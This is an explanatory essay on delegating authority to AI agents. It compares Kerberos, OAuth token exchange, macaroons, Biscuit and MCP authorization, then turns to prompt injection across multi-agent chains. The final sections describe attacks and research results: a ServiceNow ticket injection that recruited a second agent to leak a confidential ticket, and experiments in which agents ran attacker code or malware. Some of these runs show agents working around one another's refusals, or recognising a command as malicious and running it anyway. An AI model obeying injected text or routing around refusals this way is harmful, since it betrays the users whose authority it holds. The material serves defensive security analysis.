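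Changing one program at a time is harder when the programs belong to different companies. Habitat Chronicles uses the example of Mint, a service that gathered its customers' financial data by logging in to their banks with their passwords. Mint promised that it would only read the data, but the passwords let it do anything the customers could. Each bank could instead have issued a read-only capability that the customer could cancel. According to the essay, there was no technical obstacle to this, but all the banks and services would have had to agree on a method and change their systems, while passwords already worked everywhere.

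Capabilities also leave open what to grant. Habitat Chronicles argues that ordinary use settles most of this, as when someone grants access to a file by picking it from a dialog. But when Alice tells an agent to "deal with my mail", she hasn't picked anything. Somebody still has to turn the instruction into grants, and Bucci and colleagues think a language model probably can't be trusted to do it. They suggest cautious automatic rules, with a person deciding the ambiguous cases. They admit that such rules are hard to write, and companies have struggled with them for years even without AI agents.

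### May a delegate delegate further?

Some designers also want to control what happens to a permission after they grant it. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* describes three ways to do this. The permission may carry a mark that forbids passing it on, a limit on how many further steps it can be passed along, or a list of who may use it.

He argues that all three require the person who sets the limit to know how the delegate's business works. A limit of three steps may work for a supplier until it adds a security check that takes a fourth. The limits can also prevent careful delegation. Suppose Bob may search and update a database but may not delegate, and he wants to run a search with a program he only half trusts. Because he can't give the program permission only to search, he may give it his own credentials, which also let it update the database in his name. The log then doesn't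 show that the program was involved, just as it wouldn't if Bob relayed the program's requests.

Karp would replace the prohibition with a request, such as "Please do not delegate", or with a stated policy. A delegate who broke it would give a reason, which the owner could read in the log and use to improve the policy. Bucci and colleagues mention an experimental system that warned users when a delegation broke company policy and let them go ahead if they justified it.

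In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a stricter framework for agents that delegate to other agents. Each agent passes on only the permissions that the subtask needs, and "meta-permissions" determine which permissions it may grant. The framework includes meta-permissions because an agent may be competent to use a permission but not to judge whether another agent is. Such an agent might need an outside verifier's approval before granting the permission. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would revoke its permissions along the whole chain.

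They also propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains. At set points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent has no money to pay damages, so accepting liability would only mean something if a person or company agreed to pay them.

The two positions agree that delegates should pass on less authority than they hold, that it should be possible to revoke each grant separately, and that a record should lead back through the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests using tokens, based on an existing design called macaroons, to which each agent in a chain can add further restrictions. Karp wants to protect this kind of attenuation.

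The two positions conflict when the verifier refuses or takes too long to answer. The agent still has its permission and its task, and if it can communicate with the other agent, it can share the permission or relay requests. Tomašev and colleagues don't explain how the verifier would detect this. They propose a design but report no trial of it, so there is no evidence yet on how often agents would bypass an approval step. Karp supports his position with what he has seen in years of consulting, and he gives no figures either.

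His argument doesn't apply where the system controls every channel between programs. There, Alice can prevent further delegation by never connecting the payment agent to anyone else, as Miller and colleagues propose for confinement. A mark on the permission is weaker because it leaves the connection in place. But agents that deal with vendors, banks and other people's agents need connections, and Tomašev and colleagues have such agents in mind.

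It makes sense to treat limits on what a grant permits differently from limits on who may use it. Suppose Alice's payment agent ignores a ban on delegation and relays payment requests from an unknown agent. The object that controls access to her account still allows payments to only one vendor, up to 200 dollars. The ban's only effect is that the log doesn't name the other agent. An approval step could still be useful if the agent gained something by asking, such as a higher limit or a record that clears it of blame, and if a narrower grant remained available after a refusal.

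Karp's alternative, a polite request, is also less certain to work with AI agents. He expects most people to obey a reasonable request unless it keeps them from doing their jobs. Bucci and colleagues, whose report he edited, think AI agents are likely to ignore restrictions on delegation and to share credentials more readily than people do, because the threat of punishment has little effect on them. If they are right, a polite request would restrain an AI agent no better than a prohibition, and Alice would have to rely on the limits built into the grant.

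## Tickets and tokens: delegation across a network

A capability in KeyKOS or E is hard to steal because one system controls every program that might hold it. Alice's email agent, payment agent and bank may run on computers owned by three companies, and no single operating system controls them all. Programs on a network therefore show their authority by sending data, such as a ticket or token from a server that the other side trusts. Cryptography can stop the holder from forging or altering that data, but anyone who receives it can still copy it, so designers have to limit what each copy can do and where it works.

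### Kerberos: a service that acts as the user

Kerberos is a login system from MIT that Windows networks have used since Windows 2000. When Alice logs in at work, a central server called the Key Distribution Center gives her computer a ticket-granting ticket. Her computer uses this to get service tickets, each of which works at only one service, such as the mail server or an internal website.

Suppose the website has to look up Alice's records in a database. Her service ticket works only at the website, so the website needs another way to query the database for her. In Windows 2000, an administrator could mark the website's account as trusted for delegation. The website then received Alice's ticket-granting ticket and could act as her with any other service. Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions* says this "unconstrained" delegation was too risky to enable in a company, because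 administrators couldn't exclude servers they didn't trust. An attacker who took over the website could act as everyone whose ticket-granting ticket it held.

The risk could also cross administrative boundaries. A Windows "forest" is a group of domains under common administration, and one forest can trust another's users. Microsoft warns that administrators of the service's forest decided whether to allow delegation, although the credentials belonged to users from the other forest. An attacker who controlled the service's forest could obtain those users' ticket-granting tickets.

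Windows Server 2003 added constrained delegation, in which an administrator lists the services that the website may contact for its users. The website sends the Key Distribution Center the service ticket it received from Alice and asks for a ticket to the database. The center issues one only if the database is on the list. The website no longer needs Alice's ticket-granting ticket, so an attacker who takes over the website can't use that ticket to open her mail.

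The list restricts where the website can act as Alice but not what it can do there. If the payment agent were such a service and the bank were on its list, the agent could make any payment that Alice could. In Microsoft's sample program, the database also identifies the requester as the user at the browser. Despite its name, constrained delegation is therefore closer to what this reference calls impersonation.

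The 2003 release also introduced "protocol transition", which lets a service obtain a ticket in a user's name without any credential from that user. Microsoft intended it for websites where people log in by some other method. A domain administrator has to switch it on for each service, and can mark sensitive user accounts as exempt. Once it is on, an attacker who takes over the website can use the database in the name of people who have never visited the site.

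At first, constrained delegation worked only within one domain, and the domain's administrators managed the lists. According to Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview*, the people who ran the database couldn't find out which services could reach it in users' names. Windows Server 2012 therefore moved the list to the database's account. The database's own administrator now specifies which services, including those in other domains, may act for users there.

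| Arrangement | Who limits the website | What an attacker who takes over the website can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (Windows 2000) | Nobody, once an administrator has trusted it | Any service, as any user whose ticket-granting ticket it holds |
| Constrained (2003) | The domain administrator | The listed services in its domain, as its users, or as nearly anyone if protocol transition is on |
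| Resource-based (2012) | The administrator of each database or other target | Every service that lists the website, as nearly anyone |

The last row lists "nearly anyone" because the Key Distribution Center always allows protocol transition in the 2012 arrangement. Windows adds a mark to show whether the user proved their identity or the website asserted it. The database's administrator can use that mark in an access control list, but has to know to do so.

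### OAuth: scopes and audiences

Kerberos suits an organisation whose administrators manage both users and services. Alice and her bank share no administrator with the company that makes her payment agent. OAuth, the usual method on the web, lets Alice grant an application some access to her account without giving it her password. The application sends her to an authorization server, where she logs in and approves the access. The server then gives the application an access token to send to the bank with each request.

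Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short pieces of structured text that the authorization server signs. Each statement in the text is called a claim. The "scope" claim lists what the application may do, in words that each service defines. The "aud" claim, short for audience, identifies the service that should accept the token, and "exp" gives the token's expiry time.

The bank determines whether Alice can limit the agent to 200 dollars. If it offers only the scopes "read" and "pay", she must allow every payment or none. A bank could define a scope that includes a vendor and an amount, but the agent's developers would have to learn that bank's notation.

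The audience claim guards against a different danger, that a service will reuse a token it receives. Suppose Alice's token for a budgeting service also worked at her bank. The budgeting service could then forward the token to the bank and act as her application there. The bank prevents this only if it checks the audience and rejects tokens that name another one. Researchers at Google and two universities complained in 2014 that developers often ignored OAuth's security guidelines, including one that tells applications to check whether a token was meant for them.

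### Token exchange

Alice approves one application at a time, but the invoice passes through two agents before it reaches the bank. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. It is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), often called RFC 8693.

The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will do the work. It can also state the service where it wants to use the new token and the scope it needs. In the invoice task, the exchange could go as follows:

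1. The email agent has a token from Alice that lets it submit invoices to the payment agent and do nothing else.
2. The email agent sends the invoice and this token to the payment agent.
3. The payment agent sends the token to the authorization server as the subject token, adds its own token as the actor token, and asks for a token that works at the bank.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens, looks up what Alice has allowed, and issues a new token.

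The new token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://bank.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "pay:vendor-417:max-200",
  "exp": 1791374400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "email-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

| Claim | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| iss | The authorization server that issued the token |
| aud | Only the bank should accept it. |
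| sub | The payment comes from Alice's account. |
| scope | Up to 200 dollars to vendor 417, in a notation that this bank would have to define |
| exp | The token expires at 12:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, given in seconds since the start of 1970. |
| outer act | The payment agent is making the request. |
| inner act | The email agent acted before it. |

If the payment agent had sent no actor token, the server could have issued only an impersonation token, with Alice as the subject and no "act" claim. Jones and colleagues also call it impersonation when the recipient can't tell the two parties apart, even if the token expires in a minute and permits only one operation. Such a token limits what the agent can do, but the bank's log will show only Alice, whereas a delegation token also names the agent.

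The standard doesn't require the new token to carry less authority than the old one. In the example it carries more, because the email agent's token did not permit payments. The authority to pay comes from the rule Alice set for the payment agent, and the authorization server has to apply that rule correctly. An error in the server's policy can give an agent more authority than Alice intended, even if every signature is valid.

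A program can also ask for too much by requesting one token for several services, because every scope then applies at every service. A token with the scopes "read" and "pay" for both the mailbox and the bank gives four rights, including the right to read Alice's bank statements, when the task needs only two. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

### What the bank may do with the chain

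The nested "act" claims can cross from one company's computers to another's, which seems an improvement on LambdaMOO's callers(). But under the standard, when the bank decides whether to allow the payment, it must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, here the payment agent. Earlier actors are "informational only", so a bank that follows the standard can record that the email agent was involved but can't refuse the payment for that reason.

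The authorization server can still check the email agent one step earlier, when the payment agent asks for the exchange, because the email agent is then the current actor in the subject token. A subject token can also contain a "may_act" claim, which names the party that may become the next actor. At each exchange, the server can therefore check the immediately preceding agent, much as caller_perms() does, but the standard does not allow the bank to apply a rule about the whole chain.

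The authorization server also has to attest to the delegation chain. If the payment agent forwards a request from an unknown agent, no token exchange takes place, so the unknown agent never appears in a token.

Ibrahim and Li, who want agents to have their own identities, object more broadly that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once the server has issued it, whereas an agent's situation changes and the agent may delegate again at any point. Token exchange only partly answers this objection, because every further step needs another request to the authorization server. The objection is weaker against tokens that their holders can narrow without asking anyone.

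### Macaroons: restrictions that nobody can remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes such a token, intended as an improvement on the web cookie. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction and pass on the result.

The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code for any message, but someone who has only the message and the code can't work out the key. In a macaroon, each code becomes the key for the next one.

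Suppose Alice's bank gives her a macaroon for her account. The bank keeps a secret root key and computes the first signature, *s0*, from that key and the identifier. Alice then adds three restrictions on her own computer:

```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "grant 7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "vendor = 417")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 200")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-10-08 12:00")
```

She gives the payment agent the identifier, the three restrictions and *s3*, but none of the earlier signatures. When the agent pays, it sends all of this to the bank. The bank starts from its root key, repeats the four calculations and compares the result with *s3*. If they match, the bank checks that the payment satisfies every restriction.

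The payment agent can hand a narrower version to a bank-transfer agent by computing *s4* = HMAC(*s3*, "amount <= 180") and passing on *s4* without *s3*. Both limits on the amount now apply, so the bank-transfer agent can transfer at most 180 dollars. Adding "amount <= 5000" would not raise the maximum, because the limit of 200 dollars would still be in the list.

Removing a restriction is much harder. To remove the expiry time, the payment agent would need *s2*, but it has only *s3*, which was calculated with *s2* as the secret key. If it deletes the expiry time and keeps *s3*, the bank's calculation ends at *s2* and the signatures don't match. They also don't match if it changes 200 to 2,000, because every later code depends on the earlier text.

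Alice needed neither the bank's help nor a program of her own between the agent and the bank. That is an advantage over a caretaker, which has to be running whenever the agent makes a request. But the bank checks a restriction against only one request at a time. The capability object in the previous section subtracted each payment from the remaining limit, whereas "amount <= 200" would let the agent pay 180 dollars repeatedly until the macaroon expired. To enforce a total, the bank has to add up the payments itself, which it can do using the identifier, "grant 7731", because it stays the same in every narrower copy.

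### Asking a third party

Some conditions are beyond the bank's knowledge, such as whether Alice has approved a payment. A third-party caveat makes the holder obtain proof from another service. Suppose Alice wants an approval service to ask her on her phone before each payment:

1. Alice's software chooses a new key and adds a restriction that contains two encrypted copies of it. One copy, together with the condition "Alice approves the payment", is for the approval service. Her software encrypts the other with the macaroon's current signature, so that the bank can read it.
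2. The payment agent sends the first copy and the details of the invoice to the approval service.
3. The service asks Alice. If she agrees, it uses the new key to create a second macaroon, called a discharge. It can add restrictions to this, such as "amount = 180" and an expiry time one minute later.
4. The agent combines the signatures of the two macaroons, which ties the discharge to this grant, and sends both to the bank.
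5. The bank recalculates the signature that encrypted its copy of the key, recovers the key and checks the discharge.

The bank needs no relationship with the approval service. The fourth step protects an agent that contacts a false bank by mistake. Without that step, the false bank could reuse the discharge with a macaroon of its own that required the same approval.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for such schemes. According to Birgisson and colleagues, López-Alt proved three constructions secure and showed that the encryption in the first step must also detect tampering. The proofs cover forged or altered macaroons, but not a service that checks the wrong condition.

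### Public-key versions and Biscuit

Only the bank can verify a macaroon, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key can create unrestricted macaroons. The payment agent therefore can't tell whether a macaroon supposedly from Alice is genuine until it tries to use it.

Biscuit, an open-source design, removes this limitation with public-key signatures, which use a private key to sign and a public key to verify. The issuer signs the first block of the token and includes a new public key in it. The matching private key travels with the token. To add a restriction, a holder writes another block, signs it with that private key and includes a second new public key. The holder then passes on the token with the second private key but not the first. The next holder can add blocks but can't remove the last one, because that would require the first private key. Anyone with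 the issuer's public key can check the chain.

Birgisson and colleagues had outlined a similar chain of keys but considered it too slow for general use. On a 2.33 GHz server, they measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, 458 for a signature with RSA (the most common public-key method at the time), and 54,000 for generating a new RSA key pair. Key generation time matters most because every delegation needs a new pair. Newer signature methods generate keys far faster, so this objection is much weaker than it was in 2014.

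Biscuit also changes how restrictions are written. In a macaroon, a restriction is a string of bytes, and Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) says that every developer has to invent a way to write and test them. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language, in which Alice's limit could read `check if amount($a), $a <= 200`. Different services can then share software for evaluating restrictions, but they still have to agree on the vocabulary. If the bank's software calls the amount "sum", the check finds no amount and the payment fails.

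The four designs differ in whom an agent has to contact before it can pass authority on:

| Design | What passing on authority requires | Who can verify the result | Whom the credential identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos constrained delegation | A ticket from the Key Distribution Center, and an administrator's list | The service the ticket is for | The user |
| OAuth token exchange | A new token from the authorization server | The service the token is for | The user, the current actor and possibly earlier ones |
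| Macaroons | A calculation by the holder | Only the service that issued the macaroon | Nobody, unless a restriction names someone |
| Biscuit | A signature by the holder | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Nobody, unless a block names someone |

Macaroons and Biscuit are better at attenuation, and token exchange is better at recording who acted. An OAuth token can itself be a macaroon, which combines some of both strengths. In a slide presentation, the security engineer Neil Madden (2024) shows standard OAuth fields such as scope, audience and expiry time as restrictions on a macaroon. If a holder adds an earlier expiry time, that one applies. But he also gives reasons not to use macaroons, including that they have no standard, and he calls the most common software library for them quirky.

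### Theft, withdrawal and unknown restrictions

All the tokens described so far can be bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief who copies Alice's macaroon can use it, within its restrictions, until it expires. An AI agent that has a token in the text it reads may be talked into sending it to someone. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that a holder shorten a token's life to a few seconds before sending it, or restrict it to one network address. A restriction can also require the holder to prove possession of a private key, so that a copied token is useless alone. Jones and colleagues advise that authorization servers authenticate any program that asks for an exchange, because otherwise a thief could trade one stolen token for others.

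Withdrawing a token is difficult because the bank can verify it without consulting the person who granted it. If the bank keeps its root keys in a database, it can delete the one for grant 7731, but this disables that macaroon and every copy derived from it, including copies Alice wanted to keep. She can avoid that by asking for a separate macaroon for each agent or by using a third-party caveat that requires fresh proof that the grant is still in force. Biscuit's documentation excludes revocation from the design's goals, since someone has to store the list of withdrawn tokens elsewhere. In token exchange, revoking the first token doesn't by default revoke the tokens that agents obtained with it, which matters most when a task is already running.

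Restrictions also depend on the service that evaluates them. If the bank doesn't recognise a restriction, it should refuse the request, as it does in the procedure that Birgisson and colleagues give. This is safe, but Alice can only use restrictions the bank already supports. A restriction also doesn't account for operations that did not exist when she wrote it. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that at first only lets people read files and later adds an operation for deleting them. Because reading was once the only operation, the old macaroons don't restrict which operations they allow, so they would now permit deletion. The service has to either refuse deletion requests that use old macaroons or record in each macaroon which version of the service it applies to.

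### Authenticated delegation for AI agents

A service may be unable to detect that a request made with an ordinary OAuth token comes from an AI agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, so that services can verify three facts: that the other party is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The user would issue the agent a signed credential containing the agent's identity, properties and permissions, along with information about the user.

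They object to limits that are never sent to the service. A user can tell an agent to spend no more than $200, but the model may misread the instruction or follow a stranger's text instead. The company that runs the agent can block websites or actions, but the bank has no record of those blocks either. In their flight-booking example, the user could paste a credit card number into the conversation and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but they prefer that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. Alice's vendor and amount restrictions follow the same principle.

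In another example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials and receives a patient's full record, including a video. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. South and colleagues think that a credential describing the agent's limitations would let the portal request human review. This might help, though describing limitations is different from granting permissions. Alice can decide how much her agent may spend, but she has to rely on the agent's maker to describe accurately what it can't do.

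They also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can reject a work credential used for private purposes, or the reverse. Separate credentials can't stop the assistant from repeating in one context what it remembers from the other.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Agents reach woah through the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools, which applies several of these ideas. An agent's software is the client, and each tool runs on a server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional and defines it only for servers that clients reach over HTTP, the web's protocol. Servers that communicate through standard input and output, as many local ones do, should not follow this specification.

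The current revision of the protocol, from 28 July 2026, requires the client to state a token's audience (the server it is for) when requesting it, and requires the server to verify that each token it receives was issued for its own use (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client's statement binds the token to that server only if the authorization server supports this feature. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates the requirement on clients to June 2025. The changes it lists for the July 2026 revision include the formal deprecation of an older way for clients to register with an authorization server.

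These rules address token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for someone else and forwards it unchanged to another service. Suppose Alice's payment agent uses an invoice tool that looks up payments at her bank. If the tool forwards the agent's own token, the bank may treat the request as coming from the tool, or assume the tool has already checked the token. An earlier draft of the Model Context Protocol's security text calls this a confused deputy problem, because the bank can act on authority that nobody has properly checked. The tool should instead get a separate token for the bank.

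The *Playbook* claims that the audience rules made most of the companies' own patches against confused deputies unnecessary. This is plausible for tokens that reach the wrong service. But Tymshare's compiler would have passed an audience check, because it used its license on the system that had issued it. Similarly, binding a token to the bank doesn't help when a stranger's message leads the payment agent to use it for the wrong payment.

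The protocol also leaves developers to decide how a tool gets its separate token. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) reported in May that a request to add explicit support for exchanging tokens on a user's behalf was still open, and that companies were improvising this step in every integration. For example, if a tool uses one bank token for all its users, the bank can't tell Alice's request from anyone else's.

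Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe permissions as coarse-grained both in this protocol and in Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Their survey covers several research systems that offer finer control. CAPMAS chooses a scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions, then issues macaroons that agents can only narrow. AIP ties a signed credential to a specific call. Zhou and Zhang note that choosing the scope may depend on a language model. Cryptography prevents later agents from enlarging the grant, but it can't correct a first grant that was too wide.

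### Standards and drafts

Developers who want to build on these designs can rely on some more than others:

| Design | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Token exchange, with the "act" claim | Adopted IETF standard |
| A parameter for stating a token's intended service | Adopted IETF standard |
| OAuth 2.1, which the Model Context Protocol builds on | Draft in the version that the protocol's July 2026 revision cites |
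| Model Context Protocol | Published industry specification |
| Consistent rules for "act" across kinds of token | One person's draft |
| Macaroons | Published research, with no formal standard |
| Biscuit | Open-source specification |
| South and colleagues' credentials for agents | Research proposal |

Biscuit is a project of the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software. The foundation reviewed the project's creation in February 2025 and lists versions of Biscuit in several programming languages.

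The draft on "act", *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses gaps in the adopted standard. McGuinness observes that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to represent a delegated actor across the different kinds of OAuth token, or say how to indicate whether an actor is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and still be unable to read each other's delegation chains. McGuinness intends the document to become a standard, but anyone may submit such a draft, and its first version expires on 1 November 2026.

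### Permission without intent

Better standards would make it easier for the bank to verify that the payment agent may pay vendor 417 up to 200 dollars, but they would not establish that Alice wants this payment. If a stranger sent a forged 180-dollar invoice, the email agent would submit it with a valid token, the authorization server would issue a valid token for the bank, and the payment would satisfy every restriction. The "act" claims would list both agents but not the stranger, who supplied only text and never held a token.

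Surapani and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two records. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where the information behind a request came from. The tokens in this section carry only the first. A mailbox appears in both records, because an agent needs permission to read it and it contains messages from strangers. They argue that a system should consult both records at every tool call, the first to determine what authority is available and the second to determine whether the text that prompted the action should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority.

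A third-party caveat that requires Alice to approve each payment would make the decision depend on her intention again. So would SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out exactly that operation. Both ensure that the bank makes the payment Alice approved, but she may approve the forged invoice herself if it looks like the vendor's usual bill.

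## When AI agents delegate to one another: how authority leaks

A forged invoice misleads Alice's agents about a fact. A stranger's message can also change what the agents try to do, for example if it contains instructions for whichever agent processes it to pay a different vendor or forward a bank statement.

### Instructions and data in one text

In a prompt injection, a model follows an attacker's text as if its user had written it. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the attacker puts it in an email, web page or document that the agent reads later. Alice mainly has to worry about indirect injection, because strangers can write to her but can't talk to her agents.

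A model receives the developer's instructions, Alice's request, the stranger's email and the results of earlier steps as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part comes from, but the model has to interpret the labels too. Zhou and Zhang point out that the code of a conventional program fixes which calls the program can make and keeps untrusted data apart from the logic that chooses between them. An agent instead chooses its next call by reading text that mixes instructions with whatever it has found so far.

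An agent's credentials stay the same whatever it has read. If the email agent has a token for sending mail, the token works whether Alice or a stranger's message prompted the email. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of models. They class it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the human user's authority to act on untrusted content.

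Hardy's compiler was easier to repair than a language model is. Giving it a separate capability for each file fixed the problem for every name a customer could type. A developer can rewrite a model's instructions or train it to ignore commands in documents, and either may make failures rarer. But no line of code determines whether the model treats a sentence as an instruction, so nobody can verify that it will do so correctly for every possible message. Alice's email agent might ignore an injected command a hundred times, then follow it when someone changes the wording.

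### Three failures in a chain

When agents delegate to one another, a stranger can exploit a right that the agent reading the stranger's text doesn't have. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this and related failures can happen, even when one organisation controls every agent. Gradient Institute prepared this framework for the Australian government's industry department.

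An agent may treat a request from another agent as already approved. Alice's payment agent receives the same kind of request whether the email agent is passing on Alice's wishes or a stranger's. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to this mistake because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

An agent without a right may also launch a new agent that has it. Suppose the email agent can't pay but can start other agents and choose their settings. It could create one with payment rights and give it the invoice, without persuading the existing payment agent to pay it. A strict capability system prevents this because a creator can give a new object only rights it already holds. Many agent systems have no such rule unless someone adds it.

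Finally, sub-agents (agents started by another agent) may keep running after their supervisor stops. Suppose Alice notices a wrong transfer and shuts down her payment agent, which had already started two bank-transfer agents. Those two agents keep working through their lists of invoices, and Alice may not know they exist.

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at each delegation and checking it again at every sensitive action. They also want shutting down a supervisor to stop its sub-agents, much as deleting a user ID in UserFS stops the processes under its children. That may fail if the supervisor crashes before it can tell them to stop, so they suggest giving each agent a time limit and capping how many sub-agents can run at once.

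The framework doesn't estimate how often this happens. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, except in programming tools that start worker agents for parts of a job. Their customer-facing systems usually ran only one agent at a time. But office agents working for different people could affect one another through shared documents and calendars.

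### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Agents in its Now Assist product can find and recruit one another without anyone putting them in the same workflow. AppOmni, a security company, showed how a user with few rights could exploit this to read a confidential ticket. The Hacker News (2025) covered the finding in November. AppOmni's Aaron Costello carried out the attack in a test he had set up himself:

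1. Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's.
2. As that user, he submitted a ticket asking any agent that read it to copy a confidential ticket's description into this one, with other agents' help if necessary.
3. An administrator set an agent to work on the submitted ticket. The agent's job was to read tickets and summarise them.
4. The system brought in a second agent that could update records. The confidential text ended up in the user's own ticket, where the user could read it.

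The access control list had correctly prevented the user from opening the confidential ticket directly. It didn't stop the agents because, by default, they run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, in this case the administrator. Semli's attack in LambdaMOO worked the same way, through a program that checked who had begun the task and not who had made the request. The attack on the agents also fits Karp's narrow definition of a confused deputy, since the user named a ticket he had no right to read.

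TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. In Costello's test, however, both agents ran with the administrator's privileges, and the recruited agent contributed a tool for changing records. Giving each agent only a few tools therefore offers little protection if it can ask another agent to use the missing tool.

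Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Both language models that customers could choose supported it, the system put agents published to the same channel in one team, and it made each published agent discoverable by the others. The attack also required the agents' tools to run without human confirmation. ServiceNow offers a supervised mode that asks for confirmation first, and a setting that can override this mode is off by default. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

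According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News that the behaviour is expected under certain default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's answer is fair in that the software did what its settings specified. But an administrator who published two agents to the same channel also let each use the other's tools, and Costello writes that people often didn't realise this.

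AppOmni had a commercial interest in the problem. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a product for detecting such attacks, and Costello's report recommends it. The report gives no figures for how many customers had a dangerous configuration. Its account of the attack is more reliable because it gives specific steps and settings that other researchers could check.

### Experiments on trust between agents

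*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether a web page could make a group of agents run code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The tests used three open-source frameworks for building such groups. Typically, an agent called an orchestrator assigns work to others, such as one that reads files and one that runs code.

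The user asked the agents to look at a web page. The page contained text that looked like an error report and steered the agents towards running a harmful file. The file-reading agent passed the false report back to the orchestrator, which treated it as a problem to solve and asked the code-running agent to run the file.

The researchers tried two versions of the user's request with three kinds of false error, running each combination ten times. The table shows how often the code ran:

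| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45 to 64 per cent for the five set-ups, although the simple means of the figures above are higher for most of them. Where the researchers tried older prompt injection texts, the texts succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs.

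The models' refusals offered little protection. The groups of agents using GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of direct user requests to run harmful code and never ran it, but they ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of attempts when the web page steered them towards it. In several runs, the agent that wrote code recognised the danger and put warnings in its output, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In another run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment saying not to execute it, and a third agent executed it.

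The researchers call this a confused deputy attack and say the confused agents are those that pass along the attacker's request as a trusted report. But the attacker needed the right to run code, which the file-reading agent didn't have. The agent that had this right and used it for the attacker is the clearest deputy in Hardy's sense.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared how 18 models responded when the same command to install malware reached them in different ways. They tried six wordings, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once.

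| How the command arrived | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| The user typed it | 17 of 18 |
| The agent found it in a document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent passed it on | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the command when it came from a document, and Llama 4 also refused it from a user. But all three ran it when another agent passed it on. When the user typed the command, five models, including Llama 3.3, identified it as malicious and ran it anyway.

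Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but their experiment doesn't establish this because it changed more than the sender. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the calling agent's instructions, and it received the bare command, without the persuasive text that accompanied it in the other tests and may have aroused suspicion. A fairer comparison would have a user send the same bare command to an agent with the same job. The results do show that a model may refuse a command in one role and carry it out in another.

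All the models in both experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so Alice can't infer from the percentages how often today's agents would fail. Lupinacci and colleagues also deliberately gave the agents only brief instructions about security. But the system's design creates the route from an agent that reads untrusted text to one that can run code, and using a better model doesn't remove it.

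Adding another agent to approve requests may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

### Authority drift

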